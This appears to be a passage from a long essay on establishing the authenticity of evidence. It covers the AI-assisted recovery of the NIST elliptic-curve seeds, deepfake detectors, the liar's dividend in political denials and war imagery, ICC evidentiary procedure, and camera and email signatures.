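where p is a large prime number and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains that the method is secure because one calculation on such a curve is easy to do but very hard to reverse. As far as anyone knows, this is true for nearly every value of b. But someone who secretly knew of a rare type of weak curve could choose b to produce one, a deliberate weakness known as a backdoor.

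As a safeguard, the designers put a 20-byte seed through a hash function and derived b from the output instead of choosing it directly. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can aim for a particular result. However, a designer who tries enough seeds can still find one that gives a weak curve, so it matters how the designer chose the seed. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification". The US standards agency, NIST, adopted the curves in 2000. People had some reason to be suspicious because, as Cook notes, the NSA put a backdoor in a random number generator.

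Jerry Solinas of the NSA gave the best available account of the seeds. In 2014 he told the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein that he had hashed a humorous English message, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but no longer remembered its exact words. Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* repeats the explanation that hashing a phrase was meant to reassure people that the NSA had not picked a weak seed. Solinas died in early 2023. That October the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* to anyone who could recover the phrases, but the people who tried found nothing.

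### Running the generator backwards

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model, without mentioning the phrase. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes.

Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, describes the method. Claude guessed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s and tested whether they looked like its output. The generator that fitted, lrand48, stores a 48-bit number X and updates it at each step by the rule

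next X = (a × X + c) mod 2⁴⁸

where a and c are fixed, public numbers. The generator outputs only the top 31 bits of X. Stored in a 32-bit block, such a number always starts with a zero, and some of the seeds had a zero at the start of every 32-bit block. Anthropic put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 5,810.

The seeds for the curves above contain even less, only one byte (8 bits) from each step. But twenty bytes hold 160 bits, more than enough to determine a 48-bit number. Claude used lattice reduction, a standard mathematical technique, to find the X that fitted all of them. Because a is odd, each step has exactly one possible predecessor, so Claude could then run the rule in reverse. It went back until it reached the form X has when the generator starts, which contains the starting number. In each case this was a clock reading, in seconds since the start of 1970.

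For the curve P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 (universal time) on 16 August 1997. The NSA's program tried each successive 20 bytes from the generator as a seed and rejected any that gave an unusable curve. The 1,842nd seed it tried was the one published. All ten seeds of this kind came from runs that started between May 1997 and April 1998.

### Why anyone could check it

Anthropic published the clock readings, the number of attempts and a short program that regenerates the seeds. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes checking the result by writing his own version of the program in another programming language. Anyone else can check it the same way without trusting Anthropic, Claude or the NSA.

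The match could hardly be a coincidence. The generator has 2⁴⁸ possible values of X, so it can produce at most 2⁴⁸ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible twenty-byte seeds. If Solinas had hashed a joke, the chance that a given seed would match any of the generator's outputs would be at most 2⁴⁸ / 2¹⁶⁰ = 2⁻¹¹², or about 1 in 5 × 10³³. Ten seeds match, and even one would be overwhelming evidence for the generator.

This greatly weakens the suspicion of a backdoor but does not quite eliminate it, because the NSA could have tried many clock readings and kept one it liked. Valsorda calculates that two years of clock readings, about 63 million seconds, would have given it about a billion options (2³⁰) if it could also choose among the first 16 suitable candidates from each run. The best-known proposal for how the NSA might have planted a weakness, from Bernstein and Tanja Lange, needed 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion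 times as many. The NSA could still have found a curve with a secret weakness if that weakness affected one curve in a million. But researchers have studied these curves for more than 25 years and would probably have found a weakness that common.

The runs also produced eleven usable seeds that the NSA skipped, and nobody knows why. Valsorda suggests a bug in the NSA's program may have rejected about half of the usable seeds. Anthropic thinks the skipped seeds are too few to make deliberate selection plausible. The result concerns only how the NSA chose the seeds and does not prove that the curves are secure.

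A person could have done this work much earlier, because the generator was decades old and the seeds had been public since 2000. People had instead pursued Solinas's recollection, which was apparently honest but wrong. AI helped here mainly by quickly trying an idea that nobody had properly tested.

### Dates and places with a margin of error

Most attempts to trace an item produce an estimate that nobody can confirm exactly. *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (2025), by Yannis Assael, Thea Sommerschild and colleagues, describes Aeneas, a model trained on Latin inscriptions. Aeneas identified the correct Roman province, out of 62, for 72% of test inscriptions. Its dates were on average 13 years away from the ranges historians gave.

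In *Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis* (2025), Mladen Popović and colleagues trained a model called Enoch on the handwriting of 24 radiocarbon-dated samples from the Dead Sea Scrolls. Its average error against the radiocarbon dates was about 28 to 31 years. Enoch then dated 135 other scrolls, and experts in ancient handwriting judged 79% of the estimates realistic.

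An error of thirty years would not matter much for a forgery like the Donation of Constantine, which was written about four centuries after its supposed date. But these tests measured how well the models date authentic texts, not how well they recognise forgeries. Enoch uses the shapes of letters to estimate a date, so if a modern forger copied them carefully from a real scroll, it might give the forgery an ancient date.

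AI models can suggest where a photograph was taken, and people can often check the answer. In 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat gave 20 models the same 25 unpublished travel photographs. Only three, all from OpenAI, did better than Google Lens, an image search tool. Newer models are probably better, but even an unreliable one can be useful. If it suggests a particular street, an investigator can compare the buildings with satellite images and ignore the model's reasons. When a model attributes an anonymous letter to a particular official by its style, the attribution is harder to check because the official's emails or drafts may be the only outside evidence.

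### When the verdict is only an opinion

People who ask a chatbot whether an image is real usually can't check the answer in this way. In June 2025 a fake video of a bombed airport drew almost 7 million views on X, and hundreds of users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it was real. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Grok's answers sometimes changed from one minute to the next, from "likely shows real damage" to "likely not authentic". The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* reports that during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Grok wrongly identified one image as old and stuck to this answer for hours.

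Even a model that gave the same answer every time might not end a dispute, because people who dislike the answer can call the model biased or find another model that disagrees. Claude's claim that the seeds came from a clock settled the matter because a sceptic could enter the clock reading and get the seed. Without that check, the claim would have been just as easy to dismiss.

### Combining detectors

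Most verdicts on images and recordings still depend on detectors, and a single detector is often weak evidence. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, measured how much it helps to require several to agree. Ali ran four detectors and a watermark check on 200 AI-generated images and 200 photographs. The last column below is calculated from these counts:

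| Flags required | AI images caught, of 200 | Photographs wrongly flagged, of 200 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 196 | 56 | 3.5 |
| At least two | 183 | 4 | 46 |
| At least three | 138 | 0 | Probably above 38 |

Requiring a second flag made the evidence about 13 times as strong and missed only 13 more AI images. The size of that increase is uncertain because finding no false alarms among 200 photographs is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.83%.

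This works best when the detectors make different mistakes. All the false alarms here came from two of them, which flagged 19% and 11% of the photographs. If their errors were independent, about 2% of the photographs, or four of the 200, would set off both detectors, and four did. But on a larger set of 2,000 photographs, the two shared about 33 false alarms, where independent errors would have produced about 18. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would therefore overstate the evidence.

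The photographs were also at least twelve years old, so the test does not show how often the detectors would flag pictures from recent phones. Ali did not compare the combinations with a single detector at a stricter setting, and one commercial detector caught 84% of the AI images with no false alarms. A forger can also run the same detectors and release only an image that passes them all.

### Invented forensic results

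In the 2026 Iran war, people also used fake or meaningless analyses to discredit genuine photographs. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes two cases.

On 1 March the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. A user on X then posted coloured "heatmaps" of the pictures, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and claimed the pictures were very likely AI-generated. Two experts examined the heatmaps and found they did not look like the output of real forensic tools. One thought AI had made the heatmaps and pointed to the legend, which read "Low / High / Map".

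The other case involved a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement of a new Supreme Leader. A group calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute posted an error level analysis of it. This is a real technique that involves saving a picture again and mapping how much each part changes. Edited parts may change differently from the rest. But the journalist Craig Silverman found that the group had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons and text. Taking a screenshot compresses a picture again, so the result was not evidence about the original. The group's thread still got more than 600,000 views.

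The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* treats both cases as part of Iran's information campaign. This seems doubtful, because Kouchari worked for a state-affiliated outlet and Iran's government had good reason to want people to believe pictures of bombing victims and loyal crowds.

A real forensic result should come with the file, the tool and its settings, so that someone else can repeat the analysis. Asking for these would have exposed the screenshot immediately. But repeating an analysis takes time and some skill, and most people who saw the heatmaps would not have tried. Kouchari posted his unedited pictures next to the published ones, but predicted that this would not persuade his accusers. He later deleted the post.

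Better evidence than the files came from a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had taken pictures of the same scene seconds later from another position. His pictures are strong evidence that the scene was real, but both men worked for the same agency, so someone who distrusted the agency would find them less convincing.

### Where AI can't shorten the wait

AI can shorten a dispute most when the evidence is available and the delay comes from examining it. A model could probably have noticed within minutes that the Niger letters named the wrong foreign minister, but the CIA would first have had to accept a copy. Nobody in London had the original Zinoviev letter, so a model could have examined only the English text.

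Sometimes one organisation holds the best comparison material. Dawn reported that the satellite company Vantor used its own images to help confirm that satellite pictures circulating during the 2026 war were fake. An investigator without such images would have had to wait for a company or government to release some.

Other tests need the object itself. In 2020, investigators for the Museum of the Bible in Washington concluded that all 16 of its supposed Dead Sea Scroll fragments were forgeries. Under a microscope, they saw that ink had run into cracks in the leather, which was already old when someone wrote on it. An AI model given only ordinary photographs might well have missed this.

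Even with full access, an AI may find no surviving evidence of where an item came from. Claude could trace the seeds because the NSA had used a weak generator that leaves a pattern in its output. If Solinas had rolled dice and thrown away his notes, the seeds would have been more random, but no analysis could have shown where they came from.

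## Denying genuine evidence

The people who attacked Erfan Kouchari's photographs of Tehran posted heatmaps to support their claims, but someone can also deny genuine evidence simply by calling it AI. In 2019 the American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such denials the liar's dividend. As Dashti summarises their argument, once people know that convincing deepfakes exist, anyone facing authentic evidence can benefit from the mere possibility that it was fabricated.

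The size of the liar's dividend depends on how people react when someone calls evidence fake. They may doubt it more or less than they should, and Bayes' rule gives the amount of doubt that is justified.

### How much doubt is reasonable

Suppose a damaging recording of a politician appears, and fact-checkers examine it and find nothing wrong. Let q be the share of such recordings that are fabricated, and s the share of fabricated ones that the checks catch. Assume for now that the checks never reject a genuine recording. All the genuine recordings then pass, along with the fakes that the checks miss, so

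P(genuine | passes) = (1 − q) / ((1 − q) + q(1 − s))

The remaining probability, that the recording is a fake that slipped through, is the room for denial.

If 5% of damaging recordings are fabricated and the checks catch 90% of the fakes, then out of 1,000 recordings, 950 genuine ones and five fakes pass. A recording that passes has a 5 in 955 chance of being fake, or about 0.5%. If half of all damaging recordings are fabricated and the checks catch only half of the fakes, 500 genuine recordings and 250 fakes pass, and the chance is 33%. A politician's claim that a recording is fake, despite its passing the checks, is very unlikely to be true in the first case, but a fair-minded listener has to take the denial seriously in the second.

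| Share of damaging recordings that are fake | Room for denial if checks catch 90% of fakes | Room for denial if checks catch 50% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% |

In this example, the spread of forgery does more damage than weaker detection. Increasing the share of fakes from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds of forgery by 19, while reducing the detection rate from 90% to 50% multiplies them by five.

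The calculation leaves out the denial itself, which can be weak evidence that the recording is fake. Suppose everyone who is falsely accused denies it, but only half of the people caught on genuine recordings do. A denial is then twice as likely if the recording is fake, so it raises the probability of a fake from 33% to 50%. If all the guilty people deny it too, the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the probability stays at 33%. Liars therefore benefit when other guilty people confess, and the benefit shrinks as more of the guilty lie.

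Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use a fuller version of the same formula. They add f, the share of genuine recordings that a detector wrongly flags, and c, the share of genuine recordings that carry a signed record of origin. For an unsigned recording that passes the detector,

P(genuine | unsigned, passes) = (1 − q)(1 − c)(1 − f) / ((1 − q)(1 − c)(1 − f) + q(1 − s))

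When f and c are zero, this reduces to the simpler formula. Without signing, if a detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, a recording that passes is 97% likely to be genuine when one in ten recordings is fake, and 88% likely when three in ten are.

A detector's false alarm rate matters more for the recordings that fail its test. When fakes are rare, about half of the recordings that a good detector flags can be genuine, as with the 90% accurate test described earlier. A politician whose genuine recording is flagged can cite the test result, which is a much better excuse than the general existence of deepfakes.

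Darapaneni and colleagues admit that their model assumes voters update their beliefs based on the evidence, and they doubt that most voters do. They also note that q depends on how many fakes campaigns choose to make and what platforms choose to promote.

The larger omission in both models is partisanship. They give every listener the same q and s, but a loyal supporter may think that 80% of the damaging recordings of her candidate are fabricated and that fact-checkers catch only half of the fakes. On those assumptions, a recording that passes their checks is 33% likely to be genuine. Her neighbour, who puts the two numbers at 5% and 90%, gets 99.5%, and neither has made a mistake in the calculation. The models also cover only what people believe about the recording, and a voter can accept that it is genuine and still support the politician.

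### Experiments with false denials

Grohmann, Halle and Appel write in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* that only one earlier series of experiments had tested whether people benefit from calling genuine footage a deepfake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the five experiments in that series on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. None of the four was still in office or running for it. In most of the experiments, participants then saw either no response or one of two invented denials, one stressing how much false information was circulating and the other blaming the politician's opponents. In two of the experiments, some participants watched the remark on video while others read a transcript.

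Politicians gained support by denying evidence presented as text. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read the transcript and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Across the four experiments that compared denial with silence, denial raised support by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations, a moderate effect for a single short statement.

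Denials mostly failed against video. The denial about false information made no measurable difference in either experiment. Blaming opponents did nothing in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. The wording may explain part of the gap between text and video, because the politicians called the video a deepfake but called the written story false. People may find it easier to believe that a reporter got something wrong than that somebody built a fake.

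Partisanship mattered less than one might expect. When politicians blamed their opponents for a written story, their support rose by 0.28 standard deviations in their own party and by 0.17 in the other, although the two parties' levels of support had started far apart.

It is less clear that the denials worked by changing beliefs. In the earlier experiments, support rose but belief in the scandal did not reliably fall. When the last experiment asked more directly whether the politician had really made the remark, 44% of people who saw no denial thought so, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw one. Some voters may simply like a politician who responds forcefully to accusations.

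The third experiment compared the claim about false information with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim worked better than the apology, but its advantage over the plain denial was small enough to be due to chance. The liar's dividend may therefore have been about as large before anyone had heard of deepfakes, though this experiment used only text. In the second experiment, a fact-check rejecting the denial eliminated a small gain in support.

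### Does video still hold up?

Grohmann and colleagues thought the result for video was too reassuring. Deepfakes had improved, and participants had found half of the videos in the earlier study somewhat familiar, which may have made those videos harder to deny. So in early 2024 they ran their own experiment with 182 people, mostly students, recruited largely through German-language social media.

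Participants watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech. The researchers asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

The two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale of leadership ability when they denied the video, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Participants also rated whether the video was manipulated, from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. The averages were 5.21 and 4.12 after a denial, and 4.09 and 3.32 after an apology. For one politician, the average rating of a genuine video was close to undecided even after participants had read an apology.

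This is evidence that a denial can make people doubt genuine footage, but it does not overturn the earlier result, because the comparison is different. Schiff and colleagues compared denial of a video with silence. Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, and a politician who apologises for being drunk at work has admitted to it. Only about a sixth of the denial's advantage (0.20 of 1.22 points) came through the belief that the video was fake. Much of the rest may reflect the damage done by confessing.

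Denying a real video still largely fails when compared with staying silent, but the evidence for this predates the wide availability of good video generators, and the finding has probably weakened since. The one success against video came in the later of the two American experiments, when only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%. A fair test would repeat the comparison with silence, using unfamiliar footage and voters who have a stake in the politician.

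### Real and alleged deepfakes in Sudan

Voters with a stake are easier to find in a civil war. Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been fighting since April 2023. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) studied how people on X reacted to one deepfake and one false claim of a deepfake.

In March 2024, a foreign news presenter posted a recording in which the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order an attack on civilians. Sudanese fact-checkers found that it was AI-generated. Of the 106 most-liked comments, 82% rejected the post and 9% accepted it. Few commenters seem to have recognised the fake, since only about 10% of the reasons that Mohamed coded mentioned fakery. Distrust of the presenter made up 37%. In another 16%, commenters accepted the recording as real but disputed the presenter's account, for example by arguing that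 the army had good reason to use the buildings in question.

In July 2023, a conversation involving the politician Mubarak Ardol was leaked. The recording was authentic, but Ardol falsely claimed that it could be fake, since anyone could find samples of the speakers' voices and AI could now imitate them. It seems that almost nobody believed this. Of 105 comments, 91% rejected the claim and 2% accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce people talking over each other, local slang and inside jokes. Others pointed to Ardol's reputation.

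A third rumour was more successful. Early in the war, army supporters claimed that the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was dead and that videos of him were AI-generated. Mohamed cites a survey by the fact-checking group Beam Reports in which 378 people had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing reports of his death. Only 53% of them thought the video was real.

Comments are a rough guide to belief, and the most-liked ones on X come from people with strong views. Mohamed also labelled each comment by its attitude to the whole post, so someone who "distrusted" the al-Burhan post may have believed the audio. Still, people rejected a convenient excuse from Ardol, a politician they disliked, but many accepted a similar excuse for believing that Hemedti, a warlord they hated, was dead.

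### Gabon's New Year's address

The best-known genuine video that people took for a deepfake is older than today's generators. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view for months while his government issued vague statements. On 31 December it released a video of his New Year's address, in which he looked stiff and spoke oddly. A political rival, Bruno Ben Moubamba, called it a deepfake. Other critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the usual number, according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video*.

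On 7 January 2019 a group of soldiers in Gabon took over state radio and announced a new government. The coup attempt failed within hours. The soldiers' leader said Bongo's address had "reinforced doubts" about his ability to do the job, according to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019).

The soldiers' own words offer little support for the account, often repeated, that a deepfake rumour set off the coup in Gabon. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* (2019) argues that the mere idea of deepfakes was enough to speed up the country's unravelling. But in the statement quoted in Internet Without Borders' *Gabon*, the soldiers condemned those who were putting on show "a patient deprived of many of his physical and mental faculties". They were objecting to a real video of a sick man, so proof that the footage was authentic would have given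 them no reason to stay in their barracks.

Experts were slow to reach a verdict. In March 2019 the forensics specialist Hany Farid told Mother Jones that something did not look right, while the detection company Deeptrace Labs thought the video was probably not a deepfake, but neither would give a definite answer. In October, MIT Technology Review reported that forensic analysis had found no manipulation. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery.

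The matter was more or less settled for outside experts in nine months, but it took longer in Gabon. Bongo's appearance at a parade in August 2019 should have helped, but the government also punished journalists who reported on his health. In December, Julie Owono of Internet Without Borders said people were even considering whether an impersonator was running the country, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Welcome to the age of uncertainty* (2019).

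### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026 American strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. On 3 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of rows of new graves, according to Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran*. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the photograph AI-generated.

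Investigators found that the photograph was authentic. The verification Rigot cites is a post on X by the journalist Malachy Browne. It came about 27 hours after Araghchi's post, based on the posting times encoded in X's post numbers. This was very quick, and a newsroom or foreign ministry willing to wait about a day could have had a sound answer.

About ten hours after Browne's post, an Indian user on X still claimed in a "fact-check" that another picture of the same burial site showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. In July, *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) reported that President Trump had dismissed evidence of American responsibility for the strike as "AI", although internal Pentagon investigations had acknowledged that responsibility.

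One of those denials concerns whether the photograph of the graves is genuine, and the other concerns whose missile hit the school. Browne's verification settled the first question for people who follow that kind of work. But a genuine photograph shows only that people dug graves. Establishing whose missile it was took other evidence, which the president of the country responsible was still rejecting four and a half months after the strike.

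### Netanyahu's proof of life

In March 2026, rumours spread on social media that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. He posted a video to show that he was alive, but people doubted it. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) quotes its researcher Alberto Fittarelli as saying that Netanyahu's need to prove he was not AI-generated "shows that the risk cuts both ways". The previous autumn, Citizen Lab had found that an Israeli-backed campaign was using AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government.

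By 25 March Fittarelli was treating it as obvious that Netanyahu was alive, so researchers had settled the question within the month. Citizen Lab reports no single test that settled it for the people spreading the rumour. Another video was unlikely to persuade them, because they had already decided to discount that kind of evidence. A head of government has better options, such as meeting foreign officials or journalists who would have no reason to cover up his death. Those witnesses are an independent channel in the sense used earlier.

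Most people have no such witnesses. Fittarelli also pointed out that verifying everything is exhausting and that not everyone has the means to do it.

### Had trust already gone?

A sceptic could argue that much of this can be explained without AI, because denial succeeds where people already distrusted whoever supplied the evidence, and "it's AI" is only the newest way to express that distrust. Mohamed similarly argues that Sudan's problem stems more from what people want to believe than from the small number of deepfakes in circulation.

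Gabon fits the sceptical view very well. The Bongo family had ruled for half a century, the government had given conflicting accounts of the president's health, and its critics were right that he was seriously ill. If deepfakes had not existed, the critics would probably have said that he was drugged or that the footage was old. Iran fits too. Rigot reports that during the attacks of June 2025, many Iranians assumed their government was exaggerating or inventing the death toll until they saw the damage themselves. Decades of official lying had taught them to distrust it. Anyone who knew about the AI campaign against Iran also had some reason to be wary of videos from Netanyahu's side.

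Other evidence fits the sceptic's view less well. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, went online to raise money to feed his family. Rigot recounts that users on Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English words embroidered on his blanket were garbled. Misspelled English is common on cheap textiles, but also a well-known flaw of AI-generated pictures. His accusers may have distrusted online fundraisers in general, but he had no record of lying. The experiments also fit the sceptic's view less well. Denying a written story worked on voters from the other party, who had little reason to favour the politician over the reporter, and the German participants had no history with either politician.

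The sceptical view also needs to account for who is denying the evidence. Ardol used the same excuse that was available to everyone else, but it failed because commenters trusted him even less than they trusted an anonymous leak. Whether a denial works seems to depend on whether people trust the denier more than the source.

None of this conflicts with the formula. Someone who distrusts a source assigns a high q to whatever comes from it. The sceptic claims that q depends mostly on the source and only slightly on the technology. That is plausible for governments, which have always had the means to forge things, but much less so for people like Ismail. Twenty years ago a man in a tent could not have fabricated a convincing film of himself, so nobody would have had grounds to accuse him of it.

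Some of Ardol's critics wrote that he was too unimportant for anybody to bother faking his voice. This was a sensible argument when a good fake took skill and money, but it gets weaker as fakes become cheaper and easier to make. So AI probably adds most to the liar's dividend when the evidence comes from ordinary people. In 2019 Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness told MIT Technology Review that activists in Brazil already feared a film of a police officer killing a civilian would no longer be enough to start an investigation.

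### Making the objector give reasons

An objection to the authenticity of evidence takes one sentence, but answering it may require the original file, platform records, a laboratory and an expert witness. Courts can limit such objections by asking for grounds. Dashti proposes a three-stage procedure for the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and similar offences. The ICC has not yet ruled on a fully argued objection of this kind.

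The side that offers a recording must first explain what it is, where it came from, and how investigators collected and stored it. The more the case depends on the recording, the more detail the judges should expect. A video said to capture an order to commit a crime, for example, needs a much fuller account than a picture used for background.

The objector must give a reason to doubt this specific recording, but does not have to prove that it is fake. Saying that AI exists or that videos can be faked isn't enough. Acceptable reasons include a missing original, conflicting data about when the file was created, versions that do not match, or a detector alert tied to a particular face or stretch of sound.

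If the reason for doubting the recording is good enough, the judges decide how much further to check it. They might order one side to hand over the original file, hear from an expert, look for supporting evidence or give the recording less weight. Dashti proposes that they exclude it only in exceptional cases.

Bayes' rule supports the second stage. The statement "videos can be faked" is true whether or not the video in question is genuine, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not change the odds. The starting odds already account for that possibility. A missing original or a mismatch between two versions is more likely if someone has tampered with the file, so either can raise the odds of tampering.

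Asking an accused person to justify a doubt risks shifting the burden of proof onto them. The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, puts that burden on the prosecution and forbids the judges to shift it or to impose any "onus of rebuttal" on the accused. Dashti replies that the objector only has to point to a problem. If the objection fails, the recording is still not presumed authentic, and the defence can still dispute how much weight it deserves. The same rule would apply to prosecutors who challenge defence evidence. The court already requires the defence to give notice of an alibi, and this is not generally seen as making the accused prove their innocence.

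The reply is convincing as long as the threshold stays low. Dashti accepts that requiring the accused to produce an expert before the judges will consider an objection would come close to what the treaty forbids. If the defence cannot name a flaw because the prosecution holds the original file, the judges should consider ordering access to it before they reject the objection as too vague.

Dashti tests the procedure on the case of Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. The court issued a warrant for his arrest in 2017, relying partly on social media videos of executions. At that stage, the judges would only need to note briefly why they trusted the videos. At a trial, the prosecution would have to show where the videos first appeared and how investigators had confirmed the place and time. The defence would then need to do more than say that execution videos can be faked.

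The rule would sort the earlier cases fairly well. Ardol's statement that voice samples were public and AI had advanced would fail, because it applies equally to any recording of any public figure. A president simply saying "AI" would also fail. Moubamba's claim in Gabon would pass, because he described particular faults in the video, such as eyes that moved out of time with the jaw. He was apparently wrong, but it was reasonable to ask for a closer look. The accusers of Saeed Ismail also had a specific reason, which someone who knew the local markets could have answered quickly.

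Outside a courtroom, nobody can force a politician to explain why they call a recording fake. But an editor can ask what looks wrong with the recording before printing that its authenticity is "in dispute", and an official can ask the same before passing the doubt on to a minister. Asking takes far less time than a forensic examination, so it is useful even when the deadline is only hours away.

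## Signing and recording origin in advance

In Gabon, Sudan and Minab, people asked where a file came from only after it had spread, and had to work from whatever evidence was left. The maker of a record can instead attach evidence of its origin at the start, as medieval kings did with their seals. For a digital file, this evidence is usually a digital signature, which, unlike a seal, fails the check if a forger moves it to a different file.

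### How a camera signs a photograph

A digital signature needs a pair of related numbers called keys. The camera keeps the private key secret, and anyone can have the public key. When the photographer takes a picture, the camera computes a hash of it, combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and stores the signature with the picture. To check the picture, a recipient computes its hash again and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash.

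Small numbers show how this works in RSA, a widely used signature method. The camera's maker picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3 as the public key. The private key is 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. If the picture's hash is 4, then

signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

check: 16³ mod 33 = 4

The check gives back the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone edits the picture and its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4 and the signature fails. A forger who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key and sign anything. Real RSA keys usually have more than 600 digits, and nobody is publicly known to have split one of that size. Many other systems use elliptic curves such as P-256, one of the curves whose seeds Claude traced.

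The recipient also has to know whose public key it is, so the camera maker issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to one of its cameras. Someone who trusts the maker can then check pictures from photographers they have never heard of.

A valid signature proves that someone or something with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the scene in the picture happened. A forger can display an AI-generated image on a good screen and photograph it, and the camera will sign the photograph like any other. A photograph of a scene staged with actors would get a valid signature too. Cameras that record distances can make it harder to pass off a photographed screen as a real scene, because a screen is flat, but they can't detect that people are acting.

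### Content credentials

Most photographs are edited before publication, and even a small crop changes the hash. Content credentials, which follow a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), record these changes. The camera writes a manifest, a signed list of facts about how and when it made the file. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed manifest, which lists the changes and refers to the earlier one. A reader can then trace the published picture back to the camera.

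The signer is often not a person. According to C2PA, it may be a device or an application, and its identity may be pseudonymous or completely anonymous. Valid credentials show which signer signed the recorded history and that nobody has changed the file since. Whether to believe that history depends on how trustworthy the signer is, so a manifest from an unknown company's software is about as reliable as a statement from that company.

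On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera add content credentials, a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera would sign a picture it should have rejected. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that someone could combine several raw images, including one from a camera without the C2PA function, to produce an image that passed the authentication checks.

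Nikon suspended the service and, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. But heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that cameras that had not connected to Nikon's online service since the update kept signing photos. Online checking tools accepted these photos because, by default, they did not check whether a certificate had been revoked.

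In the Nikon case, the private keys were apparently never stolen, which makes the damage harder to repair. If a thief copies a key in June, investigators can still trust signatures that provably date from May, and C2PA lets a revocation apply only to signatures from certain times. But the Z6 III had the flaw from the first day of the service, so no signatures predate it, and a genuine news photograph from that first week has the same kind of signature as a composite.

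### Leaked emails with valid signatures

Mail servers have been signing messages for much longer than cameras have been signing pictures. They use DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a standard meant to stop spam. The sending server signs the message and its main headers, and the receiving server looks up the sending domain's public key in the internet's directory of domain names. The signature stays with the message, so someone who steals an email can later prove to strangers that it is authentic. Specter, Park and Green describe this unintended effect in *KeyForge*.

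This helped settle a dispute during the 2016 American presidential election. WikiLeaks had published emails stolen from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. In one exchange, Donna Brazile, a senior Democrat who had worked as a CNN commentator, passed the campaign a question about the death penalty shortly before a town hall that CNN co-hosted. In Fox News' *Donna Brazile on claims Democrats incited campaign violence*, Brazile denied receiving questions from CNN and said she had seen "so many doctored emails".

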